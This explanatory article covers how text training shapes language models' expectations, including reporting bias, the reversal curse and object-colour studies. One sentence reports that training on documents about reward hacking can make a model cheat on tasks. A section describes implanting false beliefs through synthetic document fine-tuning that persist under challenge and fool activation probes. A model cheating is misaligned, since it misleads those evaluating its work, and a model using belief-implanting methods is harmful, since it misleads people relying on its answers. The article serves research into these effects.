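# How training on text shapes what AI systems expect of the world, and how those expectations fail in use

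## What it means for a language model to expect something

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and gives a probability to everything that could come next. The systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models with further training. Most of their information about the world comes from things people wrote, so a model may have processed millions of sentences about stairs without ever having climbed any.

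A language model's *expectation* is the probability it gives to something coming next or being true. Expectations show in a model's outputs, choices or internal states. Nobody writes them in by hand. Things happen in the world, people write about some of them, and a model forms expectations when developers train it on that writing. People then use the model in situations that may not resemble the ones in the writing. Errors can enter at any of these steps. How often people write about something can differ greatly from how often it happens, which researchers call reporting bias. A model can learn a misleading pattern from accurate text. An expectation that was right when training ended can be wrong a year later. A model can also have the right expectation and still act badly, which looks much like the other failures from outside but needs a different repair.

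### Tokens and loss

Before a model processes any text, software cuts it into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. A year can take two tokens. In the open model OLMo 2, for example, "2002" becomes "200" and "2" (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026, *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*). The model uses the tokens so far, which researchers call the context, to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), illustrates this with the words "So long and thanks for", after which an example model gives 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To produce text, the program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the context and runs the model again, so the model's earlier output becomes part of what it predicts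 from.

Training uses the same probabilities. At each position in the training text, the training program looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that actually comes next, and takes the negative logarithm of it. The average of these costs is the *loss*:

L = −(1/T) × Σ log p(actual next token | tokens before it)

Here T is the number of tokens, and the sum runs over all of them. With natural logarithms, if the next token is "all", the model above has a loss of −ln 0.44, or about 0.82, on that token. If the next token is "that", the loss is −ln 0.08, or about 2.53, three times as much. A token that the model had given a probability of 0.001 would have a loss of 6.9. After each batch of text, the training program slightly adjusts the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine what it computes, in the direction that lowers the average loss.

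A language model minimizes its loss by matching the frequencies in the text. Suppose a phrase continues one way in 80% of texts and another way in the remaining 20%. A model that assigns probabilities of 80% and 20% has an average loss of 0.50. Assigning 50% to each raises the loss to 0.69, and assigning 99% to the common continuation raises it to 0.93, because the loss is so high when the rarer one appears. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) gives the general form, in which the loss summed over a document equals the entropy of the text (how unpredictable the text is in itself) plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the text's and is the only part that training can reduce.

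A language model is trained to predict text. If people write something 80% of the time and it is true half the time, the loss is lowest when the model gives it a probability of 80%, because the loss is calculated only from the model's predictions and the text.

### Why predicting text teaches anything about the world

A model that knew nothing about the world would predict text badly. Jurafsky and Martin give examples that a model can get right by storing facts, such as the last word of "The square root of 4 is 2" or who wrote *A Room of One's Own*. But memorizing is not enough, because most long passages occur only once. In *The Persona Selection Model*, an essay from the AI company Anthropic, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out that continuing a worked solution to 347 × 28 takes the procedure for long multiplication, and that predicting the moves of many different chess games takes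 the rules of chess. Learning to predict text also teaches a model patterns that nobody would choose to teach it. One of Jurafsky and Martin's examples is "The professor said that he". If the training text mostly pairs professors with male pronouns, the model will too.

Researchers can trace a few kinds of knowledge all the way from text to model. A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, or a point in a space with many dimensions. The points for the twelve months lie in a circle, those for historical years lie along a curve, and a simple linear formula can recover a city's latitude and longitude from its point. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces these patterns to how often words appear near each other. For two months, this depends almost entirely on how many months apart they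 are. The paper proves that this symmetry alone produces a circle in word-embedding models, which are much simpler than language models and learn only from counts of word pairs. It also reports finding the predicted shapes in large language models. In embeddings of moderate dimension, the circle remained even after the researchers removed every sentence that mentions two months together, because enough other words vary with the time of year to recover the seasons.

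The model learned a fact about the world, that the year is a cycle, from which words appear together. Because it learns from text, it cannot learn a regularity that leaves no trace there. Zhu (2026) applies this to action in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*. Text is full of descriptions of what people did and what happened next, so learning to predict it can give a model a world model, meaning some internal representation of how actions change things. But Zhu adds that ordinary language pretraining does not guarantee reliable predictions about unfamiliar interventions or long sequences of actions. Even a very large number of accounts of ordinary actions gives little evidence about what would happen if someone did something unusual.

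### Models of the people who write

Text also comes from authors who disagree with each other, and some of them are wrong. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) gave an account of what a model should expect after training on all of them, and much later work builds on it. A writer has beliefs and desires, forms an intention to communicate something, and produces an utterance. Only the utterance reaches the training data, but the beliefs, desires and intention behind it help to predict the rest of the document, so a model can predict better by inferring them. Andreas claims that language models sometimes infer partial representations of these mental states for whoever produced the context, and that these representations then shape what the models generate.

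A toy experiment by Andreas illustrates the idea. It used an artificial encyclopedia with three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe a different set, and O-type authors believe everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article has a single, unnamed author. Andreas generated 10,000 such articles of ten propositions each and trained a small neural network to predict them. Articles sampled from the trained network contradicted one another, as the encyclopedia's do, but each fitted a type of author: 31% fitted an A-type, 33% a B-type, and 36% only an O-type. A linear classifier identified the type of author with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token. When Andreas started the network in the average state for A-type articles, it produced A-type propositions 89% of the time.

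On Andreas's account, the question of whether this network as a whole believes the A-type propositions has no answer, because beliefs exist only for the particular author the network is modelling in a given context. Applied to real models, this means that an expectation depends partly on whose text the model is, in effect, continuing.

Some evidence from real models supports this. Andreas cites a network that Radford and colleagues trained on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings. One of its neurons tracked whether a review was positive or negative with 92% accuracy, and setting that neuron's value by hand changed the tone of the reviews the network generated. TruthfulQA, by Lin and colleagues, bears more directly on truth. It is a set of questions for which the most common answer on the internet is wrong. With an ordinary prompt, a model answered about 38% of them truthfully.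 A prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" raised this to 58%, and one full of conspiracy theories lowered it to below 20%. Neither prompt contained anything about the questions. So some of the wrong answers came from modelling the wrong sort of author, not from missing knowledge. It is harder to tell how many, since 42% of the answers were still wrong with the professor prompt. The models are also old, and Andreas says explicitly that each experiment shows only a small part of belief or intention, far from a complete author.

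### From pretraining to deployment

Developers build current systems in stages. In the first and largest, *pretraining*, a model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which is good at continuing all kinds of documents.

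*Post-training* turns the base model into an assistant or an agent, a model that acts over many steps by calling tools or controlling a device. It has two main methods. In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), developers train the model with the same prediction loss on example prompts paired with responses it should imitate. In *reinforcement learning* (RL), the model acts, a person or a program scores the result, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what scored well. In Andreas's terms, post-training determines whose text the model is continuing. Marks and colleagues argue that it mostly refines one character, the Assistant, out of the many that pretraining taught the model to simulate, though they leave open how much of an assistant's behaviour this explains.

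RL also changes the standard the model is trained to meet. Pretraining trains the model to reproduce mistakes that are common in the text. When a program checks whether the model's code runs or its sum is correct, those mistakes earn no reward. This correction applies only to what is scored, and when people do the scoring, the model learns what people approve of.

*Deployment* is the use of a trained model on real inputs, with real effects. *Distribution shift* is any difference between the situations a model was trained on and those it encounters in use. Some shift is unavoidable, if only because the world keeps changing after the training text ends. A model's *prior* is what it expects before it takes account of the evidence in its current input. Distribution shift causes harm when the prior no longer fits the situation and the evidence fails to override it.

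A typical language model still learns mostly from text, but not exclusively. Pretraining data also include code, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists pictures and audio alongside text. One set of models in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) learned from 250 billion text tokens and 50 billion multimodal tokens, which combine text with other kinds of data such as images. Models also practice tasks during RL. A failure in a current system therefore does not necessarily come from something a person wrote.

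### Where an expectation can sit

An expectation can be found in the trained weights, in the current input, or in what the model says when asked. These can differ, and much confusion about what a model "thinks" comes from measuring one and drawing conclusions about another.

A model's weights store what it learned in training. The input, such as a document or a search result, supplies *in-context evidence*, which affects the model's computation only while it stays in the input and doesn't change the weights. The input also includes any reasoning the model has already written. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, had two models reason about the same case five separate times, then sampled several probability estimates after each piece of reasoning. Roughly half the variation in the estimates for a case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. A model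 can therefore expect different things on two runs of the same question, even though its weights are identical.

A language model can state one current year while its verb tenses imply another. Van Adrichem and colleagues gave models openings such as "In 2019 there" and checked whether a past-tense verb or a present or future one was more probable. In 13 base models, the year at which the tense flipped was on average 0.85 years from the end of the training data. The researchers also asked models for the year directly. In the OLMo 2 models they followed through training, a stable answer appeared only with supervised fine-tuning. When the prompt stated a different year, the models' direct answer matched it for 94.6% of 351 target years, and the verb tense shifted to match for 1.7%. A model told that it is 2035, for example, will usually answer "2035" but still use verb tenses that place 2030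 in the future.

*Don't Ask* (2026) reviews research showing that the confidence models express in words matches their own token probabilities only weakly to moderately. Smolin and Wilder report more encouraging results, but they compared stated probabilities with decisions. They asked each model 16 differently worded questions about each of 500 cases in three domains (screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and forecasting social-science experiments). From the answers they inferred a single hidden number per case, the model's degree of belief. In the most capable models, one stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of the number inferred from the other answers. In weak models it had much less. Asking a strong model for a probability is therefore a reasonable way to start on a yes-or-no question, but this may not extend to long tasks, which the study did not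 cover.

Researchers disagree about whether any of this should be called "belief". *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) cautiously treats a token's probability in context as only a probability. Herrmann and Levinstein, whom *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites, would use the word only for states that meet conditions of accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. The word "expectation" claims less, but the use condition matters for it too, because a model can have information and fail to use it.

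In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, navigate a small maze drawn in text, with a key to collect and a locked door to pass. They describe three cases in which the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked but moved that way anyway. These cases were selected, so they do not show how common the problem is. For a broader measurement, the researchers used the model's internal activations to estimate where it placed itself in the maze, and its past choices to estimate how much it valued each position. They then calculated how much value each move gave up compared with the best move on those estimates. Over 3,194 decisions, the average loss was 0.467 when the model had to answer at once and 0.268 after it had reasoned, even though the decoded estimate of its position became less precise. Reasoning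 brought the moves closer to the information the model had, without improving that information. An engineer who saw only the collisions would probably conclude that the model did not know where the walls were, and would try to give it better information about the maze.

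## How a statement read in training becomes an expectation

A language model can reproduce a sentence from its training text and still fail to answer a simple question about it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) demonstrated this in *Physics of Language Models* using invented people, because a model that correctly gives a real person's birthday, such as Abraham Lincoln's, may have learned it from a biography or from a quiz page with the same question. They invented 100,000 people and gave each one a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and city of work. The city of work depends on the employer, but the other details are independent, so a model can get them right only if it has memorized them.

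### Repetition and variety

Allen-Zhu and Li trained small language models from scratch on six-sentence biographies. One begins "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996." They then fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about half of the people and tested them on questions about the other half. With one biography per person, the models memorized the text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. They did best on birth dates, which always came right after the name, but still got only 33% right. A larger model that saw each biography 1,350 times had the same problem. When each person had five biographies with different wording and sentence order, the models answered 96.6% correctly. Rewording the biographies without reordering the sentences gave 41%, and reordering the same six sentences five times gave 70%.

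To find out why, the researchers trained simple classifiers to predict each detail from the model's internal state at different points in a biography. With one biography per person, a classifier predicted the employer hardly better than chance until the token just before the employer's name, when its accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. The model was predicting the employer from everything that came earlier (the birth date, Princeton, MIT), and a question that gives only the person's name supplies none of that. With five shuffled biographies per person, the classifiers could predict nearly every detail straight after the person's name. Any of the six details could now come first, so the model had to link each one directly to the name.

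The internet has many pages about famous people and perhaps one about an obscure person. Varied biographies of some people also raised accuracy on people who had only one, so text about the famous may make facts about the obscure easier to use. The form and timing of the text matter too. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the questions about half of the people into pretraining, instead of saving them for afterwards, accuracy on the other half was 86.6%, even with only one biography per person. Similarly, *From Style to Facts* found that fine-tuning Google's Gemini 1.5 models on questions and answers generalized much better than fine-tuning them on articles. It also found that numbers could be harder to retain than categories.

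The models in the biography experiments were tiny by current standards. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), which adapts the same biographies, cites evidence that small models trained on them store and use knowledge much as large ones do. That makes it more likely that the mechanism carries over to larger models, but not that the exact percentages do.

### Facts that work in one direction

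Training on paraphrases of a fact does not help a model answer every question about it. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Thirty facts always had the name first, and another 30 always had the description first. Each fact had 30 paraphrases, all in the same order.

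After training on sentences that put a description before a name, the largest GPT-3 model gave the right name for 96.7% of questions that supplied the description, but the right description for only 0.1% of questions that supplied the name. After training on sentences with the name first, it gave the right description 50% of the time and never gave the right name, which was no more probable than a random one. Adding other facts in both orders to the training data, so that the model might learn that such statements can be reversed, made no difference. But a model can easily reverse a sentence that is in its prompt.

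The training loss accounts for much of this. Training on the sentence about Daphne Barrington raises the probability of the description after the name, but the loss never depends on the probability of the name after the description. If this is the cause, changing the training objective should change the result, and it does. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, a model trained to fill in missing passages, scored about 80% on a reversal test where Llama scored zero. A fine-tuning method based on the same idea raised Llama's score by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) instead trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and also got far better results on reversed questions. They argue that more web text alone won't solve the problem, because most facts appear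 rarely and a rare fact may only ever appear in one order.

Something similar happened with real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time. Given one of those parents, it could name the celebrity child only 33% of the time, even though Berglund and colleagues gave it ten attempts and counted one correct answer as a success. For example, it could identify Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not identify Tom Cruise as her son.

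### What newer models store and what they can recall

The best evidence on models newer than GPT-3 and GPT-4 comes from *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), a Google Research study of 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. The researchers took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and asked about each in several ways. They counted a fact as encoded if a model usually supplied it when given the Wikipedia passage up to the point where the fact appears. They counted it as known if the model usually answered all four questions about it correctly without the passage. Two of these questions followed the direction of the original text and two reversed it.

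GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26–34% of the facts when they had to answer immediately, and 11–12% when they could reason first. In Google's smaller Gemma 3 models, the share of facts not encoded fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, while recall failures made up a larger share of the errors.

The definitions account for some of the gap. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tests, but it counts as known only if the model passes all four. The passage also gives the model about 100 words of help. The comparison between rare and popular facts is more convincing because both groups were tested the same way. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed. Of the encoded facts, it could directly recall 84.6% of the popular ones but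 only 63.3% of the rare ones. So when these models give a wrong answer about an obscure topic, they have often still encoded the fact.

Reversed questions are still harder, but by much less than in 2023. GPT-5 directly recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when asked in the original direction and 74% in reverse. When it reasoned before answering, the gap fell from nine points to two. Reversed multiple-choice questions were no harder than the originals, so the models could recognize answers that they failed to produce. This test differs from the original experiment because many facts on Wikipedia probably appear elsewhere on the web in the opposite order. The results therefore don't show that GPT-5 could reverse a fact it had only seen in one order.

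In models built to reason before answering, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly recalled, but at most 20% of those that were not encoded. These simple facts take no deduction, so reasoning probably helps the model retrieve them. Calderon and colleagues cite other work that attributes this partly to priming, in which a model first writes down related facts. Two of the researchers, Calderon and Yona, argue in an August 2026 Google Research post, *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, that future gains in factual accuracy may come more from better use of what models already encode than from larger models and more data.

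### From description to behaviour

A model can also act on something it has only read about. Researchers call this *out-of-context reasoning*, because the relevant information was in the training data but isn't in the current input. Berglund and colleagues tested it with 1,100 instructions of the form "Answer this question with this answer". One might pair a question about a favourite childhood book with *Charlotte's Web*. For 1,000 of the instructions, the training data also included the question followed by its answer, while for the other 100 the models saw only the instruction.

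When the researchers asked the 100 questions, Llama models gave the specified answer more than 80% of the time. The models had learned a behaviour from a description of it, although the other 1,000 examples had shown them what such instructions mean in practice. When the instructions put the answer before the question, as in "Answer with this when you see that question", accuracy was below 7%. The reversal problem affects behaviour as well as factual recall.

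In the preliminary work *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues report that training a model on documents that discuss its tendency to cheat on tasks, without showing any cheating, can raise or lower how often it cheats.

### Training a model on something false

Training a model on text about an invented person adds knowledge where the model had none. To replace an existing expectation, researchers at Anthropic developed *synthetic document fine-tuning*, which Wang and colleagues published in April 2025. Developers first write a detailed description of a world in which a false claim is true. A language model then turns this description into thousands of varied documents, such as news articles, research papers and textbook passages, that presuppose the claim. Finally, the developers train the target model on these documents with the ordinary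 pretraining loss.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used a version of this method to test how deep such beliefs go. They chose 24 false claims and usually trained a separate copy of Llama 3.3 70B on each, with 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages. They compared this training with putting each claim in the model's prompt, using the most persuasive of 20 versions, and with AlphaEdit, a technique that directly edits the weights linking one concept to another.

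One of the false claims was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. Besides asking about cakes, the researchers had the model write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's equipment budget, which depends on how quickly ovens wear out. Both the trained and the prompted models used the false claims widely in tasks like these, but AlphaEdit mostly failed to produce this effect.

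Trained and prompted models behaved differently when the researchers challenged them. The researchers told each model that it had recently learned something false and should answer from common sense, asked it to find errors in a text containing the claim, and had another model argue against the claim for four turns. Prompted models often abandoned the claim, while trained models mostly kept it and some argued back. An untrained model told to pretend that a claim was true did well on direct questions but dropped the claim under scrutiny, so the trained models were probably not just pretending.

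Slocum and colleagues also let Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason, write up to about 1,200 tokens before answering, but no method of extending its reasoning consistently weakened the false beliefs. Reasoning can help a model recall what it learned in training, which in this case was false. In one case, the model noted that 350°F was the usual advice and still chose 450°F.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes an attempt to produce equally firm beliefs with a prompt. The researchers trained a model on documents, each preceded by a statement of a false fact, so that it would learn to treat facts in that position as true. This worked better than ordinary prompting, but the model still abandoned the false facts under repeated objections more easily than models trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact.

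### Which claims resist

Slocum and colleagues sorted their claims by plausibility. False events from after the training cutoff, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries, were the easiest to implant. False events from before the cutoff were harder, and technical claims that sound reasonable, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane, were harder still. Claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, were the hardest to implant and the most fragile.

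The strength of the existing expectation predicted much of the result. Before training, the researchers measured the probability the model gave to the false answer in multiple-choice questions. Across the 24 claims, this probability accounted for about 60% of the variation on most of their measures. The model's own ratings of each claim's plausibility predicted the outcome much less well.

More text can partly compensate for a claim's implausibility. Models typically began to believe the false claims after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or roughly 1 to 5 million tokens, and further documents kept strengthening belief in the least plausible claims. For plausible claims, repeating a smaller set of documents worked about as well as writing new ones. But for one implausible claim, belief reached only 50% with 2,000 distinct documents, compared with 80% with 40,000, over the same number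 of training steps.

Variety mattered here, as it had for the biographies. With the total fixed at 40,000 documents, drawing them from a wider range of ideas made little difference to performance on direct questions but greatly improved it on indirect ones, such as the question about the bakery's budget. So a model trained on paraphrases of one description can answer simple questions about the claim without working out much of what would follow from it.

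A strong result on one test may not carry over to another. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but correctly called it false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, which replicates some of the earlier Anthropic work, describes language models as having a collection of belief-like tendencies instead of crisp beliefs that researchers can easily check.

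Examining a model's internal activations does not settle how firmly it holds a claim. Slocum and colleagues trained classifiers on these activations to separate ordinary true statements from false ones, and the classifiers mostly labelled the implanted false claims as true. They did the same for prompted models, whose answers collapsed under challenge, so passing this test is weak evidence of firm belief. For a harder test, the researchers implanted 20 true and 20 false claims in a smaller Llama model and trained classifiers specifically to tell them apart. These caught most of the false claims, but missed all of the events from after the cutoff and three of the five from before it. Some of their success may come from the style of the documents, which used words expressing surprise more often than normal web pages.

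Implanting a claim can also change too many of a model's other beliefs, or too few. In *What happens when you train models on false facts*, a 3-billion-parameter model changed related beliefs in the expected direction but also changed unrelated ones. An 8-billion-parameter model kept unrelated beliefs more stable but did not always update the related ones.

### Whether a label protects the model

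People reading a novel, or an article headed "false", can learn what it contains without believing it. It is much less clear that labelling a text as fiction or false has the same effect on a language model. Training on a labelled document still lowers the loss on every sentence in it. The model could learn that such sentences appear only after that label, or it could learn to expect their content everywhere. Either would help it predict the document.

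Slocum and colleagues put the same short marker at the start of every synthetic document because earlier models kept bringing up the false claim in unrelated conversations. The marker, together with the ordinary web pages, greatly reduced these mentions but hardly weakened the belief. All of their main results come from models trained this way. A label can therefore affect when a model mentions a claim without much effect on its answers when the subject comes up.

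That marker had no meaning. In other versions, the researchers attributed the claims to real and respected institutions, to invented ones, or to nobody, and found no strong effect. Replacing technical language with everyday wording weakened belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic. Earlier work they cite, by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, had suggested that models can learn to favour sources that look trustworthy. Apparent credibility mattered little here, but every version of the documents presented the claim as true.

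*gabeorosan's shortform* describes a forum user's informal experiments with labels that contradict the text. Models mostly ignored a plain statement that the document below was false. Belief fell significantly when the document was attributed to a known fiction author, or when a credible expert's denial of about the same length was added. gabeorosan guesses that these cues look more like what models encounter in ordinary text. That would fit Andreas's account of models inferring who wrote a document, since novelists and experts write in recognizable ways, while a bare disclaimer could come from anyone. Informal experiments by one person are weak evidence about how well any particular label works. For now, developers have little reason to rely on a one-line disclaimer to keep a false claim out of a model.

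### What an experiment can show about cause

Berglund and colleagues call their GPT-4 result tentative because they did not know what was in its training data. GPT-4 might fail to name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son because few texts mention the mother first, or because OpenAI had trained it to avoid revealing information about individuals. The researchers found the same pattern in base models without such training, which makes the privacy explanation less likely, but they still couldn't see the training text. They had written all the training text about Daphne Barrington, so they could change only the word order and see which questions the model could answer.

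The same control shows that false documents can change what a model expects, even about something it previously got right. It does not show how often this happens in ordinary pretraining, where 40,000 documents rarely agree on a false claim, and the data also includes true accounts of the same subject.

Several of the claims about events after the cutoff denied surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria. The original Llama often favoured the false version even before training on the synthetic documents, because it had no reason to expect the government to fall. Anyone who tested only the trained model would have wrongly attributed this preference to the synthetic documents.

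## What people write about and what they leave unsaid

Text can mislead a model even when every sentence in it is true, because people choose what to write about and usually skip what their readers already know. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) gives examples from about a trillion words of web text collected around 2006. In that text, "murdered" appears about four times as often as "breathed", and "was late" about 15 times as often as "was on time". The text mentions people's eyes about 390 times as often as their spleens.

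For crashes, they could compare the text with official US statistics for 2006:

| Vehicle | Crashes in the US, 2006 | Mentions of such crashes in the web text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Plane | 83 | 603,933 | 7,276 |

The web text also covers other countries and years, so the last column is useful only for comparing vehicles with each other. Each plane crash gets about 2,700 times as many mentions as each motorcycle crash. Someone who estimated crash frequency from the number of mentions would conclude that planes crash twice as often as motorcycles, when motorcycles actually crashed over 1,200 times as often as planes.

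Gordon and Van Durme give two reasons for this. One is the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, which holds that speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more. People write about "a man with one leg" but not "a man with two legs". The other is that people write about what interests them. A report on a forest fire will mention the homes it destroyed, even if everyone expected that, but not what happened to the chipmunks. People also leave out unusual facts that are trivial, such as a scratch on someone's left arm. Whether a fact gets reported therefore depends on how interesting it is as well as how unusual.

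### How uneven reporting changes the proportions

Suppose that x is one possible state of something, such as the colour of a sheep. P(x) is how often that state occurs, and r(x) is the chance that a writer mentions it when it does. Its share of all the mentions is then

P(x | mentioned) = P(x) r(x) / Σ P(x′) r(x′)

where the sum runs over all the possible states x′. For example, suppose 1% of sheep are black and the rest are white, and that writers mention the colour of 50% of black sheep but only 1% of white ones. Black sheep contribute 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 and white sheep contribute 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. Black therefore makes up 0.005 / 0.0149, or about 34%, of the mentioned colours.

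Omissions don't distort these proportions if writers leave out both colours at the same rate. If they mentioned the colour of one sheep in a thousand, whatever its colour, 1% of the mentioned colours would still be black. The distortion comes from the ratio between the two values of r, which is 50 to 1 here. A reader who knows the writers' habits can also learn from what they omit, because 99.5% of the sheep whose colour nobody mentions are white.

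A language model trained on this text would learn to give "black" a probability of about 34% wherever a sheep's colour comes next, which is a poor estimate of the share of sheep that are black. To estimate that share well, the model would need to learn something about when people mention colour, or train on a different kind of text, such as a farming manual.

### Object colours and the effect of scale

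Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, compared the real frequencies of human actions with the scores that BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 gave to verbs in sentences such as "The person is ___". The models did better than raw word counts on some everyday actions, such as blinking and eating, but they exaggerated rare events such as dying even more than the text did. Overall, the word counts were closer to the real frequencies (a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 2.94) than RoBERTa (3.08) or the other two models (both 3.77). But a model trained to predict text should complete "The person is ___" with something people write, so the test can't fully distinguish a mistaken belief about how often people do something from an accurate prediction of how often they write about it.

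Colour allows a cleaner test, because researchers can ask a model directly which colour is typical. In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) asked crowdworkers how often each of 521 common objects appears in each of 11 colours, then looked at how often writers mention those colours. In Google Books, a colour word comes before 5.6% of mentions of objects with one typical colour, such as carrots, and 20.3% of mentions of objects that come in any colour, such as cars. "Green banana" is more than four times as common as "yellow banana".

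The models Paik and colleagues tested, including GPT-2 and RoBERTa, matched the phrase counts (an average rank correlation of about 0.63) more closely than they matched people's judgements (0.40 to 0.43). For objects with one typical colour, simply counting phrases in Google Books gave the right colour 43.9% of the time, and no model did better. They concluded that training on text alone inherently limits what a model can understand.

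A year later, larger models had overtaken that baseline. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) used the same objects with the prompt "It is known that most bananas have the color", preceded by five solved examples. On objects with one typical colour, the smallest GPT-3 model scored 19.7%, the largest scored 82.3%, and Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM scored 80.8%. As the models grew, their agreement with people kept rising, while their agreement with phrase counts levelled off or fell.

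Liu and colleagues suggest two explanations, which they did not test. Larger models may make better use of long passages, in which an object's usual colour comes up some distance from its name. They may also have learned what "most" implies, since writers who describe a green banana rarely claim that most bananas are green. Without the solved examples, the largest PaLM model scored only 53%. Five examples cannot teach a model the colours of nearly 200 other objects, so they probably helped by showing that the question was about typical colours. Part of the apparent bias in older models may likewise have come from prompts that left unclear what kind of text to continue. These results don't settle whether a model can know what yellow is without seeing it.

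Some recent models make the opposite error with colour. They seem to have learned what is usual and to rely on it too much. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) tested models that take images and text on objects with counterintuitive colours, and most scored around 30%. The paper attributes such failures to what the models had learned about which things usually go together. In *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025), researchers rendered several objects, including a teddy bear and a vase, in the same 957 colours, and the names models gave the colours changed with the object.

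### Inferring what nobody states

Text can imply facts that people rarely state. Gordon and Van Durme point out that "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that people have two legs. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" shows that the speaker expected it to break, and "I hadn't slept in days" shows that people normally sleep at least daily. Even a plain statement can imply what is normal, because nobody would bother to write "The tree had no branches" if most trees had none.

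Programs that searched for such phrases one pattern at a time found too few of them. A language model can combine weak evidence from many sentences, much as it can recover the circular order of the months without reading any sentence that names two of them. But combining evidence from related words can blur distinctions. Shwartz and Choi found that their models often confused colours, which appear in similar sentences but exclude one another. When they used sentences about disappointed expectations to help models choose the likelier outcome of an event, accuracy usually fell. One model rated as plausible a statement that a cook had run out of onions and yet, surprisingly, had dry eyes. It had linked onions with watering eyes but did not account for the cook having no onions.

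Newer models handle negation better, but they still tend to rely on related words. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) confirms that language models can generally tell possible events from impossible ones. This ability broke down when the possible event was unusual and the wording gave no hint, for instance because the impossible event was described in words that fit together well. This result suggests that some earlier successes came from recognizing familiar combinations of words. The study measured the probabilities that models assigned to sentences, so models that reason before answering might do better.

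In a question that spread online in February 2026, someone wants to wash their car, the car wash is 50 metres away, and they ask whether to walk or drive. They should drive because the car has to be there, which is so obvious that people have little reason to write it down. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an evaluation of 53 models in which only five answered correctly across repeated trials.

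Models that recommend walking to a nearby car wash probably have the fact they need, that the car must be there, so reporting bias probably doesn't explain the error. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended driving in 100 out of 100 trials when a prompt made it reason in a set structure. When the same instructions were placed inside longer prompts of the kind used in commercial products, it recommended driving in 0% to 30% of trials. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) attributes the error to salience, meaning that models give more weight to the stated distance than to the unstated requirement.

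Li and colleagues measured this in seven open models by varying the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. They compared the car wash with a trip to a coffee shop, where walking is fine if the shop is close. If a model treated the need for the car as decisive, it would choose driving to the car wash at every distance. Instead, the models' preferences changed with distance in much the same way for both trips, and the need for the car only made walking less likely by a roughly constant amount. Six of the models switched to driving only when the car wash was between 200 metres and 3 kilometres away. The seventh got the original question right, but mainly because it had little preference for walking anywhere.

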